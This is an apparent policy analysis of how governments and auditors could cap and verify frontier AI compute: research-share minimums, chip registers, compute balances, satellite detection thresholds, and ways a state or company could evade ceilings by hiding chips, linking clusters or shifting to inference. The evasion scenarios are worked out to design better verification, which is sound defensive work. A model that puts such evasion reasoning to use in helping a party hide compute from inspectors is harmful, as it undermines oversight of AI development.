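*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), released by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, tried to avoid classifying research. It suggested minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for "transparent" safety work. Auditors would check that the company published the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions, but would not judge whether the work was really about safety. Because of the publication requirement, the company would have little to gain from hiding capability research in the safety share. The government would measure capabilities and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast.

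These minimums leave at most 5% of compute for everything else, a third of what the November cap allows for capability research alone. The publication rule is easier to audit than a classification, but it gives every competitor any capability advance made under the safety label. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July. If R&D used two-thirds of the company's compute, safety's share of the total was about 4%, and a 25% minimum would require about six times that share.

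IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic cautions against treating the 6% as a measure of its effort on safety, because safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training. A high minimum share for safety could therefore lead companies to run wasteful experiments to fill the quota.

Customer traffic is another problem, because a company can answer a customer and then train on the same conversation. Larsen and Dean count traffic used for training as capability compute, even if the company paraphrases the conversations first. In their second split, 52% of compute serves customers. If the company trained on a tenth of that traffic instead of about a fiftieth, its capability share would rise from 20% to 24%.

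Lifland warns that a company could also have an outside firm do research with its public model and bring back the results, or do its own research with a rival's model. In the second case, the rival would record the compute as serving an ordinary customer. The principle that felipecalerof proposes would cover this, because it counts any compute or paid model access that a company controls if the outputs benefit its research.

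### Doubts and rival proposals

Larsen and Dean published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail. They think a one-year delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement. They also consider their basic audit too weak to verify a slowdown, though they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

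Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but calls them "fairly easy to game". He would combine them with safety standards and limits on the speed of progress itself. IFP, a US policy institute, would move resources away from automated AI research only after the research passed a threshold for severe risk. That would avoid slowing harmless work, but someone would have to set the threshold correctly and notice in time that a company had crossed it.

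The safety researcher Evan Hubinger would rather restrict which models a company may use for its own research than cap its research compute. Replying in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a compute cap about as good or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately, while delaying the use of new models has more effect in the long run.

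Companies have begun to publish figures, but an auditor could not rely on them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes compute allocation one of three regular measures and promises access for outside evaluators. But Gan notes that the 6% figure came from best-effort labels and the company plans its compute as a single pool, not by workload.

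### From companies to states

All these limits are meant for companies under one government, which can punish a false disclosure, but no authority can punish the United States or China in the same way. Neither country would want to show the other's inspectors the logs either, because they would contain code, datasets and customers' conversations.

A UN brief (2025) lists the allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify then or in the near future. However, David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools are not ready and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. Scher and colleagues would ban dangerous research instead of rationing its compute. Inspectors could prove a violation of a ban by finding one forbidden experiment, but to check a limit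 on the share of compute, they would have to account for nearly everything a country's chips do.

Like proportional stock ceilings, equal percentages would preserve the American lead in compute. If the cap applied to each country as a whole, a government could give its entire allowance to one laboratory, so negotiators might also need to limit each developer.

Even a small stock of hidden chips can weaken a share cap, because a party can use all of them for research. In the standard case, a party with 150,000 undeclared chips would exceed its stock ceiling by only 15% but could double its research compute. Lifland therefore wants auditors to verify a company's chip inventory as well as its allocation. Between states, this would require the same chip register as a stock ceiling.

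## Checking one ceiling against another

Inspectors can also use a chip register to work out how much computing a party could have done, and compare that figure with the work the party reports. With only a ceiling on training runs, they have no such total, so a developer could report every small run truthfully and omit a large one without anything in the reports looking wrong. If the party must also declare its chips and sites, the missing run leaves chip time that no reported job accounts for.

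### The compute balance

For any group of chips over any period:

chips × hours = chip-hours on declared workloads + idle chip-hours + unexplained chip-hours

The chip-hours that a declared workload should have taken follow from its size:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

Suppose the party in the standard case reports on a 30-day month. Its million chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, provide 720 million chip-hours. The table completes the example with invented workloads.

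| Entry | Declared FLOP | Utilisation | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 3.6 × 10^26 | 10% | 500 million |
| Training runs | 2.6 × 10^26 | 50% | 72 million |
| Experiments | 1.08 × 10^26 | 30% | 50 million |
| Idle | – | – | 70 million |
| Unexplained | – | – | 28 million |
| Total | | | 720 million |

The unexplained 28 million chip-hours are 3.9% of the month's total. At 50% utilisation, they are just enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the largest the party may carry out. Faulty chips or poor estimates could also explain the gap, so it doesn't prove that anyone trained a secret model. To fit into one month, a run of that size would have needed about 39,000 chips working throughout, the equivalent of nearly four clusters of the maximum size, so the records of individual sites should help inspectors narrow the search.

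Utilisation is the least reliable number in this calculation. If the chips serving customers ran at 9.5% of their peak speed instead of 10%, the same traffic would have taken 526 million chip-hours, and the gap would almost vanish. An error of half a percentage point can therefore hide a training run of the maximum size, or make an honest party look guilty. Inspectors need to measure the chip time of each job rather than infer it from the FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting a workload's best utilisation and power draw among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

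Small errors also add up. One maximum run equals 3.9% of the stock's monthly capacity, 1.3% of its 90-day capacity and 0.3% of its annual capacity. If an inspector accepts a 1% discrepancy every month, the unexplained compute after a year equals about three maximum runs.

Each false entry in the balance conflicts with a different piece of evidence.

| False declaration | Evidence that conflicts with it |
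|---|---|
| Too few chips | Factory and delivery records, or a count at the site |
| Too much idle time | The site's power meter |
| A training run smaller than the real one | Unexplained chip-hours |
| An ordinary workload larger than the real one | A repeat of part of the workload, which takes less time than the log shows |

Suppose a chip count, a power meter and an audit each have a 30% chance of missing a violation. If their failures are independent, there is a 2.7% chance that all three miss it. The failures are not independent if the same operator supplies all the data, so the checks are most useful when the evidence comes from different sources, such as a chip factory abroad, an electricity company and the developer.

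The balance does not detect undeclared chips doing undeclared work, because they appear on neither side of it and the declared figures still add up.

### How inspectors would observe each quantity

To check the chip stock, inspectors start from production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible today to follow every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation at a monitored site. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to trace, because inspectors must reconstruct where they went from sales records and inventories. Such records can miss many smuggled chips. Epoch AI finds evidence in indictments and press investigations for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in China. Its central estimate is more than twice that, which would be about a third of China's compute.

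Timing a chip's reply to a trusted server could also help to prove where the chip is. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), American policymakers increasingly see location checks as a way to detect smuggling. Such a check may confirm which country a chip is in, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

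Clusters are the most visible of the three quantities. At a declared site, inspectors can count machines, trace cables and read the power meter. Power readings show that chips are running but are poor evidence of what the chips are doing, and the links between chips are more informative. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on real accelerators in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. It also cites working prototypes of a bandwidth limiter and of network taps, which copy the traffic between chips for analysis.

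To check a run, inspectors combine its logs with partial re-running. An inspector can choose two consecutive checkpoints, repeat the training between them on a trusted computer and compare the result with the second one. If a run of 10^26 FLOP has 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating one interval takes 10^23 FLOP, or 28 hours on 1,000 chips. When a fraction f of the intervals in the log is false and the inspector repeats n of them at random:

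chance of finding a false one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a tenth of the intervals are false, repeating 20 of them gives an 88% chance of finding at least one false interval and uses 2% as much compute as the run itself. The comparison works best if the original calculation is exactly reproducible, but ordinary software lets chips add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that preventing this reduces speed by about 5%.

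Re-running matters even when the balance adds up, because hours can be mislabelled. For example, hours listed as customer service may have been spent generating synthetic data. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya expects that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, will not be enough.

### How ready the methods are

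Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, network taps for one and sensors such as power meters for the other. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They think a full version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, and they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified.

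The human layers could start soonest. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect states could probably circumvent the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Taps and sensors can be added to existing chips, but insecure chips might need replacing before the on-chip layer could work.

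Their confidence applies to violations that involve thousands of chips for several months. That fits a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, which a cluster of the maximum size takes 116 days to reach, but not MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which a thousand chips can reach in only 12 days.

Scher and Thiergart similarly describe several methods for each goal. They test their methods against limits on pretraining compute because a more direct goal, such as checking that a developer has shown its model to be safe, is still too poorly understood. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also consider verification workable and argue that research now would reduce its cost and the security concerns. They warn that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. Military data centres would cause a related problem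 for the compute balance. If a party could exempt 5% of its chips as military, inspectors could not account for 50,000 chips in the standard case, enough for a maximum run every 23 days.

David (in Somerville) expects that a pause today would mean shutting down data centres, and says verification tools would let them turn back on. On that view, the main harm from poor tools is the loss of AI services, at least for declared chips.

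### Declared sites and hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how enforcement changes as violations require less compute. They divide enforcement into preventing violations on monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared.

Monitoring declared sites remains feasible at any threshold, because inspectors watch each chip individually and can cut the power to a whole site if other methods fail. It costs more as more owners become able to commit a violation. Tracking new chips is nearly as robust. A lower threshold makes it easier to steal enough chips in transit, and at a low enough threshold a small secret factory might be able to make enough, but the factory would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

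Hidden sites are different because the signs that reveal them are weaker at smaller sites. The main clue in a satellite image is cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the speeds of the standard case.

| Chips at the site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Outward signs | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual on a building of this size | 28 hours | 116 days |
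| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 116 days | 32 years |

Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The evidence is a computer program that recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this is a single analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

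Electricity records become less useful in the same way. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to work through. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary commercial customers in the United States use about that much. Utilities also have no record of power that a site generates for itself.

The largest cluster allowed in the standard case is exactly the smallest that satellites can detect. That works well with a run ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, since a smaller hidden site would need more than 116 days for a prohibited run. Under a ceiling of 10^24, a site with a tenth of the chips that satellites can detect would need less than two weeks. Better algorithms make small hidden sites a greater risk under every agreement. Completing 10^26 FLOP in a year takes about 3,200 chips. At the sixfold annual rate of algorithmic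 progress, about 530 chips could produce an equally capable model one year later, and about 90 the year after that.

Ownership records cover more chips than satellite imagery does. Epoch AI has identified the sites that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it has traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million untraced. When inspectors know who owns a chip but not where it is, they can ask the owner.

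If governments track all new chips, hidden stocks can't grow, so the search for hidden chips matters mainly at the start. Hidden chips also wear out. Suppose a hidden stock of 15,000 chips loses 3,000 a year, leaving 6,000 after three years. Running the newest algorithms, those 6,000 could do what 160,000 chips could have done at the start if algorithms improve threefold a year, or what 1.3 million could have done if they improve sixfold. Wear therefore makes a hidden stock less dangerous only if its owner is cut off from most new research.

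Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals deal mainly with what happens inside monitored sites and less with the other two tasks. Because progress on detection may be harder, they don't conclude that research should shift to it.

### Errors as training runs

Percentages make verification sound more precise than it is. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of Astral Codex Ten's introduction to the plan, says the two governments would track 98.5% of chips. The AI Futures Project itself is less definite. It gives an 80% range, and at the optimistic end only 0.1% of the world's compute is unmonitored. Larsen and Dean think extra auditing could achieve a 6% error, but this is the error in a company's account of how it used its compute, not in the number of chips. The table applies these figures to the million chips of the standard case. It also includes the roughly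 5% of the world's chips that would be unaccounted for if about a million had no traceable owner.

| Error | Chips | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Maximum runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of chips unmonitored | 1,000 | 3.2 years | 0.3 |
| 1.5% of chips untracked | 15,000 | 77 days | 4.7 |
| 5% of chips without a known owner | 50,000 | 23 days | 16 |
| 6% of compute use misreported | 60,000 | 19 days | 19 |

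These times assume that the chips work as one cluster. A single site with 15,000 chips would be large enough to detect by satellite. The chips would be much harder to find if they were spread over fifteen sites of 1,000 each, but they would then need about 130 days to match the same run, based on Epoch AI's trend for the losses from distributed training.

The 6% error allows a faster run than the 1.5% error but is easier to correct. The misreported compute is on chips that inspectors have already located, so they can install better meters, limit the bandwidth or turn the machines off. They can't do any of this to chips they haven't found, which account for the 1.5% error. An agreement that has the resources to reduce only one of these errors might therefore do better to reduce the 1.5%.

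### The dispute over Plan A's verification

Plan A would combine these methods so that cheating is not worthwhile, even if neither government trusts the other. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, the technology would take one to two years to develop, and the plan assumes that computing nobody can track will not become a practical alternative for about ten years.

According to a reply defending the plan in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a secret project would struggle to stay undetected and to use the best legal models for its research, because inspectors would monitor inference. It would also have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal, even if its government had prepared skilfully. But algorithmic progress would make up for that gap in about two years at the sixfold annual rate, or about three years at the threefold rate.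 The secret project could read about much of that progress, since Plan A makes all AI research public. Plan A gives this as one of the main reasons for raising capability through more compute instead of better algorithms.

The AI Futures Project compares a secret project's compute with that of its legal rivals. In one branch of its scenario, a covert programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research. With a two-hundredth of the world's research compute, the programme is unlikely to win a race. But its chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 56 hours and one of 10^28 FLOP in under eight months. The comparison with rivals is useful if the danger lies in falling behind one, as under Plan A, which lets legal projects advance. It offers little reassurance under an agreement like MIRI's, which is meant to stop anyone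 from training such a model.

The computer that re-runs a data centre's work has to handle its code and its customers' questions, so if one government controls that computer, the other will worry about theft. Cankaya estimates that physical isolation could limit leaks to a few thousand bits a second for less than 1% of a data centre's cost. At 1,000 bits a second, a trillion-parameter model stored in 8-bit numbers would take 250 years to leak, but a page of text describing a training method would take about 16 seconds. A member of the AI Futures Project accepts that this is a problem, but mainly for less open versions of the plan, because the default version would make most of this material public anyway.

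In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that verification cannot supply legal authority, procedures for settling disputes or the capacity to enforce a decision. He argues that Plan A assumes America can suddenly direct its industry as China does, and that China can become as open to auditors as America is. His objection applies to the compute balance in any agreement. The 28 million unexplained chip-hours could be a bookkeeping error or a prohibited run, and someone has to decide which while the party insists it was an error.

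Baker and colleagues suggest a partial answer from nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors may presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate. Negotiators could also agree in advance what size of unexplained gap would let inspectors enter a site, and what size would require its owner to switch off the chips. In the standard case, a monthly tolerance of 3.9% would be too generous, because it equals one maximum run.

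## Which combinations hold against which substitutions

Even if perfect inspection confirmed that a party had kept within every ceiling, the party could still gain capability by lawful means. How much it could gain depends on which ceilings apply at the same time. This comparison assumes a party that obeys the rules it has signed, wants the most capable AI systems it can get, and starts with the million chips of the standard case.

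### Where the effort goes

The party can spend its compute on large training runs, on experiments and data generation, or on inference. A rough formula converts all three into one figure, the size of the run that would have given the same results on the day the agreement started:

equivalent run = run FLOP × algorithmic gain × (inference multiple)^(1/e)

The algorithmic gain is the factor by which experiments and better data reduce the compute needed for a given result. The inference multiple is the compute the party spends on each task divided by the usual amount, and e is the exchange rate between training and inference, usually between 1 and 2. The formula overestimates what the party can achieve, because the gains partly overlap and extra inference does little for the hardest problems.

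To double its equivalent run, the party can train with twice as much compute, use two to four times as much compute on each task, or wait about five months for algorithms to improve at the sixfold yearly rate. A run ceiling rules out the larger run but doesn't increase the compute needed for inference or research. Each use has diminishing returns, so an unrestricted party divides its chips among training, inference and research. When a ceiling stops it from adding to one of them, it puts the next chip-hour wherever the gain is now largest, and it can keep adding longest to the use with the loosest limit.

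Suppose the danger begins at the level of capability that a 10^28 FLOP training run could reach when the agreement started. With no limits, the party could complete that run in 116 days using its whole chip stock. Under a run ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, it has to make up a factor of 100 in other ways. If e is 2, a hundredfold increase in inference makes up a factor of ten, and better algorithms make up the other factor of ten in about 15 months. If e is 1, the extra inference makes up the full factor of 100 immediately. The run ceiling therefore delays the danger by between zero and about 15 months on tasks important enough to justify the expense of the extra inference. The delay is much longer for mass services, for which a hundredfold increase is unaffordable.

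Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, reach similar figures. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute for inference usually reduces training compute by about a factor of 100, and that building on an existing model can reduce it by up to another factor of ten. They propose keeping a single threshold and correcting the compute total for each saving. For example, fine-tuning would count once it exceeded 15% of the original compute, and if a developer enlarged a trained model instead of starting again, the correction would account for savings of 20 to 76%. This is simpler than adding ceilings, and it suits techniques that a developer uses before the model is finished. It works badly for inference, because nobody knows during training how much compute users will use on each task.

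### When an extra ceiling changes nothing

A ceiling binds if the party would go further without it, and is redundant if something else stops the party sooner. In the standard case, the run ceiling binds because even one cluster of the maximum size could otherwise go well past 10^26 FLOP in a year. The stock and cluster ceilings have no effect on how large the run may be. However, only the stock ceiling limits the total compute used for experiments and inference.

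In this case, the cluster ceiling never limits the total of a party that complies, but it is still worth having. It slows the party's learning from one run to the next and, more importantly, gives other governments warning time if the party cheats.

The same ceiling may also constrain one country and not another. START's throw-weight limit required nothing of the United States, which was already far below it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. Under an equal ceiling on training runs, the United States would shift its surplus to experiments and inference, which the ceiling would not limit. The ceiling would therefore favour the country with more chips, which gives China a reason to ask for a ceiling on chip stocks as well.

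Fisheries are a familiar example of limits on several attributes of one activity. When governments limited the number of boats, owners fitted bigger engines and better gear, and when governments shortened the season, crews fished harder. By the early 1990s the halibut season off much of Alaska had shrunk to a few days a year. In 1995 the US government gave each owner a share of the total catch instead, and the season lengthened to about eight months. Economists usually conclude that a limit on the result works better than several limits on inputs. But officials must be able to measure the result, and AI capability is much harder to measure than a catch of fish.

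### Five combinations and six substitutions

Each substitution in the table is tested separately. The results rest on three assumptions: a model's compute includes that of the earlier runs it builds on, chips working on one job count as one cluster, and the run ceiling does not cover data generation. An inference chip counts as a quarter of a training chip but trains at 60% of its speed. The research share, which covers training, experiments and data generation, is capped at 15%. "Slowed" means the substitution still works but takes the party extra time or compute.

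| Substitution | Run ceiling | Stock ceiling | Run and cluster | All three | All three and research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split runs | Blocked: totals carry over | Open: one run may use every chip | Blocked: totals carry over | Blocked: totals carry over | Blocked: totals carry over |
| Linked clusters | Open: no limit on size | Open: no limit on size | Slowed: illegal, but hard to see | Slowed: at most 100 clusters to link | Slowed: research chips fill only 15 clusters |
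| More inference per task | Open: no limit applies | Slowed: 860,000 hundredfold tasks a day | Open: attempts can run on separate clusters | Slowed: 860,000 hundredfold tasks a day | Slowed: 130,000 a day for research |
| Synthetic data | Open: generation is not training | Open: needs under 1% of the stock's yearly output | Open: text passes over slow links | Open: needs under 1% of the stock's yearly output | Slowed: competes with other research |
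| Discounted inference chips | Open: any number of chips | Open: the stock trains like 2.4 million chips | Slowed: a maximum run takes 48 days, but grows no larger | Slowed: runs grow no larger, but research compute does | Slowed: research gets 360,000 chips' worth, not 150,000 |
| Better algorithms | Open: about sixfold a year | Slowed: research compute cannot keep growing | Open: experiments are small runs | Slowed: research compute cannot keep growing | Slowed: a quarter to a half of the pace |

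A stock ceiling fails by itself because the party can use all its chips for one training run. Any combination meant to limit the capability of the best single model has to include a run ceiling or something else with the same effect.

A party under both a run ceiling and a cluster ceiling can still turn to inference, synthetic data and better algorithms, since neither ceiling limits how many chips it owns. If its stock grew fourfold a year from one million chips, it would have 16 million after two years and could lawfully run 16 times as many experiments. A stock ceiling stops that growth but hardly affects synthetic data, because the 2 × 10^26 FLOP of generation in the earlier example is 0.6% of what a million chips can do in a year. Counting the compute used to generate the data toward the run ceiling is a far better defence against that substitution.

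The research share matters most for algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration in AI research to AI itself. Tadepalli puts that share below half after allowing for the R&D compute the company would have added, and concludes that this favours limits on R&D compute. By the formula, cutting the research share from 66% to 15% slows progress to 51% of its old pace if the labour stays the same. But a growing share of the labour comes from AI systems that run on chips under the same cap, and if labour fell in proportion, the pace would drop to 23%. A sixfold yearly gain would become 2.5-fold with constant labour and 1.5-fold with reduced labour. The run ceiling would then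 become ten times looser in two and a half years or nearly six years, respectively, instead of 15 months. The exponents are assumptions, but even the weaker effect doubles the time the ceiling takes to loosen that much.

Audit errors also weaken a research cap less than a run ceiling. Dean and Larsen hope auditors could achieve an error of 6% of a party's compute. A party that hid that much might report a research share of 15% when its true share was 21%. By Greenblatt's formula, the extra compute would speed up its research by 16% if labour stayed the same. The same hidden compute would be enough for a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP every 19 days.

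No combination comes close to blocking extra inference. Even under the strictest, the party can run 130,000 research tasks a day, each with a hundred times the normal compute. *Beyond Training* describes this kind of substitution as already the main way of producing capability at the frontier. Negotiators would have to cut the whole stock to about 77,000 chips to bring the number of tasks down to 10,000 a day, and the public would also lose most of its AI services.

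### Ceilings that do not fit together

Knowing the number of ceilings is of little use without knowing their levels. Suppose negotiators have agreed on a run ceiling of 10^26 FLOP and a stock ceiling of a million chips. One side then offers to accept a cluster ceiling of 10,000 chips if the other two limits rise tenfold. The agreement would gain a third ceiling, which may make the exchange look fair, but it would also allow runs of 10^27 FLOP and a stock of ten million chips.

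| | Two ceilings: run 10^26, stock 1 million | Three ceilings: run 10^27, stock 10 million, cluster 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most compute in one model after a year | 10^26 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The same, if the party secretly links ten clusters | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP, worth about 6 × 10^26 |
| Chips for capability research, at 66% | 660,000 | 6.6 million |
| Breakout time for 10^28 FLOP | 116 days | 46 days, after losses from linking |

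The two ceilings do better than the three on every line. With three, the run ceiling is redundant for a party that complies, because a cluster of the maximum size would need 3.2 years to reach it. It limits only a party that cheats by linking clusters, and even then it is too high to help much. The larger stock also gives the party ten times as many chips for research.

A run ceiling and a cluster ceiling work together when the largest allowed cluster would take about as long to reach the run ceiling as other governments need to notice and respond. If they need 116 days, a run ceiling of 10^26 FLOP calls for clusters of at most 10,000 chips, which is also about the smallest site that satellites reliably find. A run ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would call for clusters of at most 100 chips, which fit in a shipping container. With that run ceiling, no cluster ceiling can both leave governments enough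 time to respond and be easy to check from outside.

The cost of evasion changes in the same way. According to Rahman's simulator, a developer who linked clusters of no more than 16 H100-equivalents could pass 10^24 FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware. Passing 10^26 FLOP would take $3.8 billion, and because small clusters limit the size of the model, the result would be only about as good as a model from an efficient run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A 16-chip limit is therefore only a minor obstacle under the low run ceiling it was designed to protect, though it would be a serious one under a high ceiling.

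### The case against layering

Every ceiling needs definitions, from who holds a rented chip to what counts as capability research, and a party that wants a looser limit will dispute them. Some definitions are also becoming harder to apply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that rules may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference. Monitors can tell the two apart now, but only while the two workloads leave different traces on the hardware. An agreement with four ceilings could end up with four sets of outdated definitions, and each amendment would need both governments' consent.

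Inspection also becomes more intrusive, since a research cap requires a view of nearly every workload. According to the forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A would let at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide serve consumers without keeping any record of their requests. Another 100 million could offer partial privacy guarantees, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection. Governments could then read almost everything that people and businesses asked of AI. A Plan A co-author replies that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. That is probably true, but it would leave more of the stock where inspectors couldn't look for forbidden work.

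More ceilings would also make negotiation harder. Leicht observes that it is easy to favour pacing and much harder to defend any of the flawed mechanisms for it. With more ceilings, each government's critics would have more clauses to attack, and each party would find more limits that hurt it more than its rival. The critique of Plan A also doubts that governments would sign without knowing how they would settle disputes, and layered limits would create more disputes to settle.

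These are good reasons to leave out redundant layers, but the burdens of different layers overlap. Lifland argues that almost every way of slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, requires auditors to know how much compute a company has and how the company uses it. Even a rule only about safeguards would require this, since a company could turn the safeguards off on hidden chips. If inspectors already keep a chip register and workload logs to enforce a run ceiling, a stock ceiling adds little to their work. The additional burden of a research cap is mostly in classifying the work. More ceilings also give negotiators more to trade. START's limits on heavy missiles and its bomber discount complicated the treaty, but each addressed a fear or an interest that a single total would not have.

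### Limiting capability instead

The most direct alternative is to measure and limit what models can do. IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks regulators should consider a model's actual capabilities and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single run. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes common limits for developers based on log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss.

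Such a limit would block much of the substitution in the "better algorithms" row. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who for this reason considers it much better than a limit based on compute alone. Developers can also measure loss during a run, so they could stop at the limit without waiting for tests of the finished model.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between about 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI would have taken 11 months to cross that range at the old pace, but would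 take less than seven weeks at the new one. After such an acceleration, a fixed FLOP ceiling would have lost much of its effect. A limit on loss would still hold, but the developers would have very little time to agree on the next limit.

Capability limits need counting rules as well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit per token. If one company's tokens average four characters and another's three, two models that predict the same text equally well might have losses of 0.70 and 0.525 per token. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would still lack a shared test text. A limit on pretraining loss also ignores reinforcement learning, as Kaplan objects, and it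 ignores inference. It could replace or supplement the run ceiling in the table, but the rows for inference and synthetic data would still need other limits.

### Limiting risk instead

Lifland and colleagues regard a pause, minimum shares of compute and limits on the models used for AI research as imperfect proxies for risk. In the long run, they would prefer to limit the risk itself, as estimated for each company by independent assessors, for example to less than a 1% existential risk per month. A company could then advance quickly when it had strong evidence of safety. It would also have a reason, which no FLOP ceiling provides, to choose algorithms that were ten times less efficient but safer.

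At 1% a month the risk would come to about 11% over a year, so even the permitted level would be alarming. The greater problem is that nobody can measure this probability the way an inspector counts chips. Lifland and colleagues concede that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the rule vulnerable to incompetent or malicious governments. The problem is worse between rival states, because American and Chinese assessors could reach very different figures for the same model and neither could prove the other wrong. A government would also have to stop the companies that failed the assessment, which would require knowing where the chips were and what they were being used for. Governments could use risk assessments to decide when to raise or lower the compute ceilings, but not as a replacement for them.

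### A near-total halt

Another objection is that if advanced AI development is too dangerous to continue, governments should simply stop it instead of building elaborate layers of limits. Nobody would then have to calculate how much research to allow. A complete shutdown would also be simpler to enforce, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it reliable even when monitoring fails. Of the six substitutions, only those on hidden chips would remain.

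That argument applies to a halt that switches the chips off. MIRI's agreement, drafted by Scher and colleagues, comes closer to a halt than any other detailed proposal, but it leaves existing models in service and so needs many of the layers that a shutdown would avoid. Its monitoring of chip use begins by establishing whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. It also has separate limits for new models and post-training, a threshold for small clusters, a chip register and restrictions on algorithmic research. These research restrictions serve the same purpose as a research share of zero in the table.

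A halt also depends more on finding small hidden sites, because its thresholds are low. Switching off every declared data centre would not affect a few hundred undeclared chips. Unless the research restrictions held, the sixfold annual rate would let those chips do work after two years that would have needed 36 times as many at the start.
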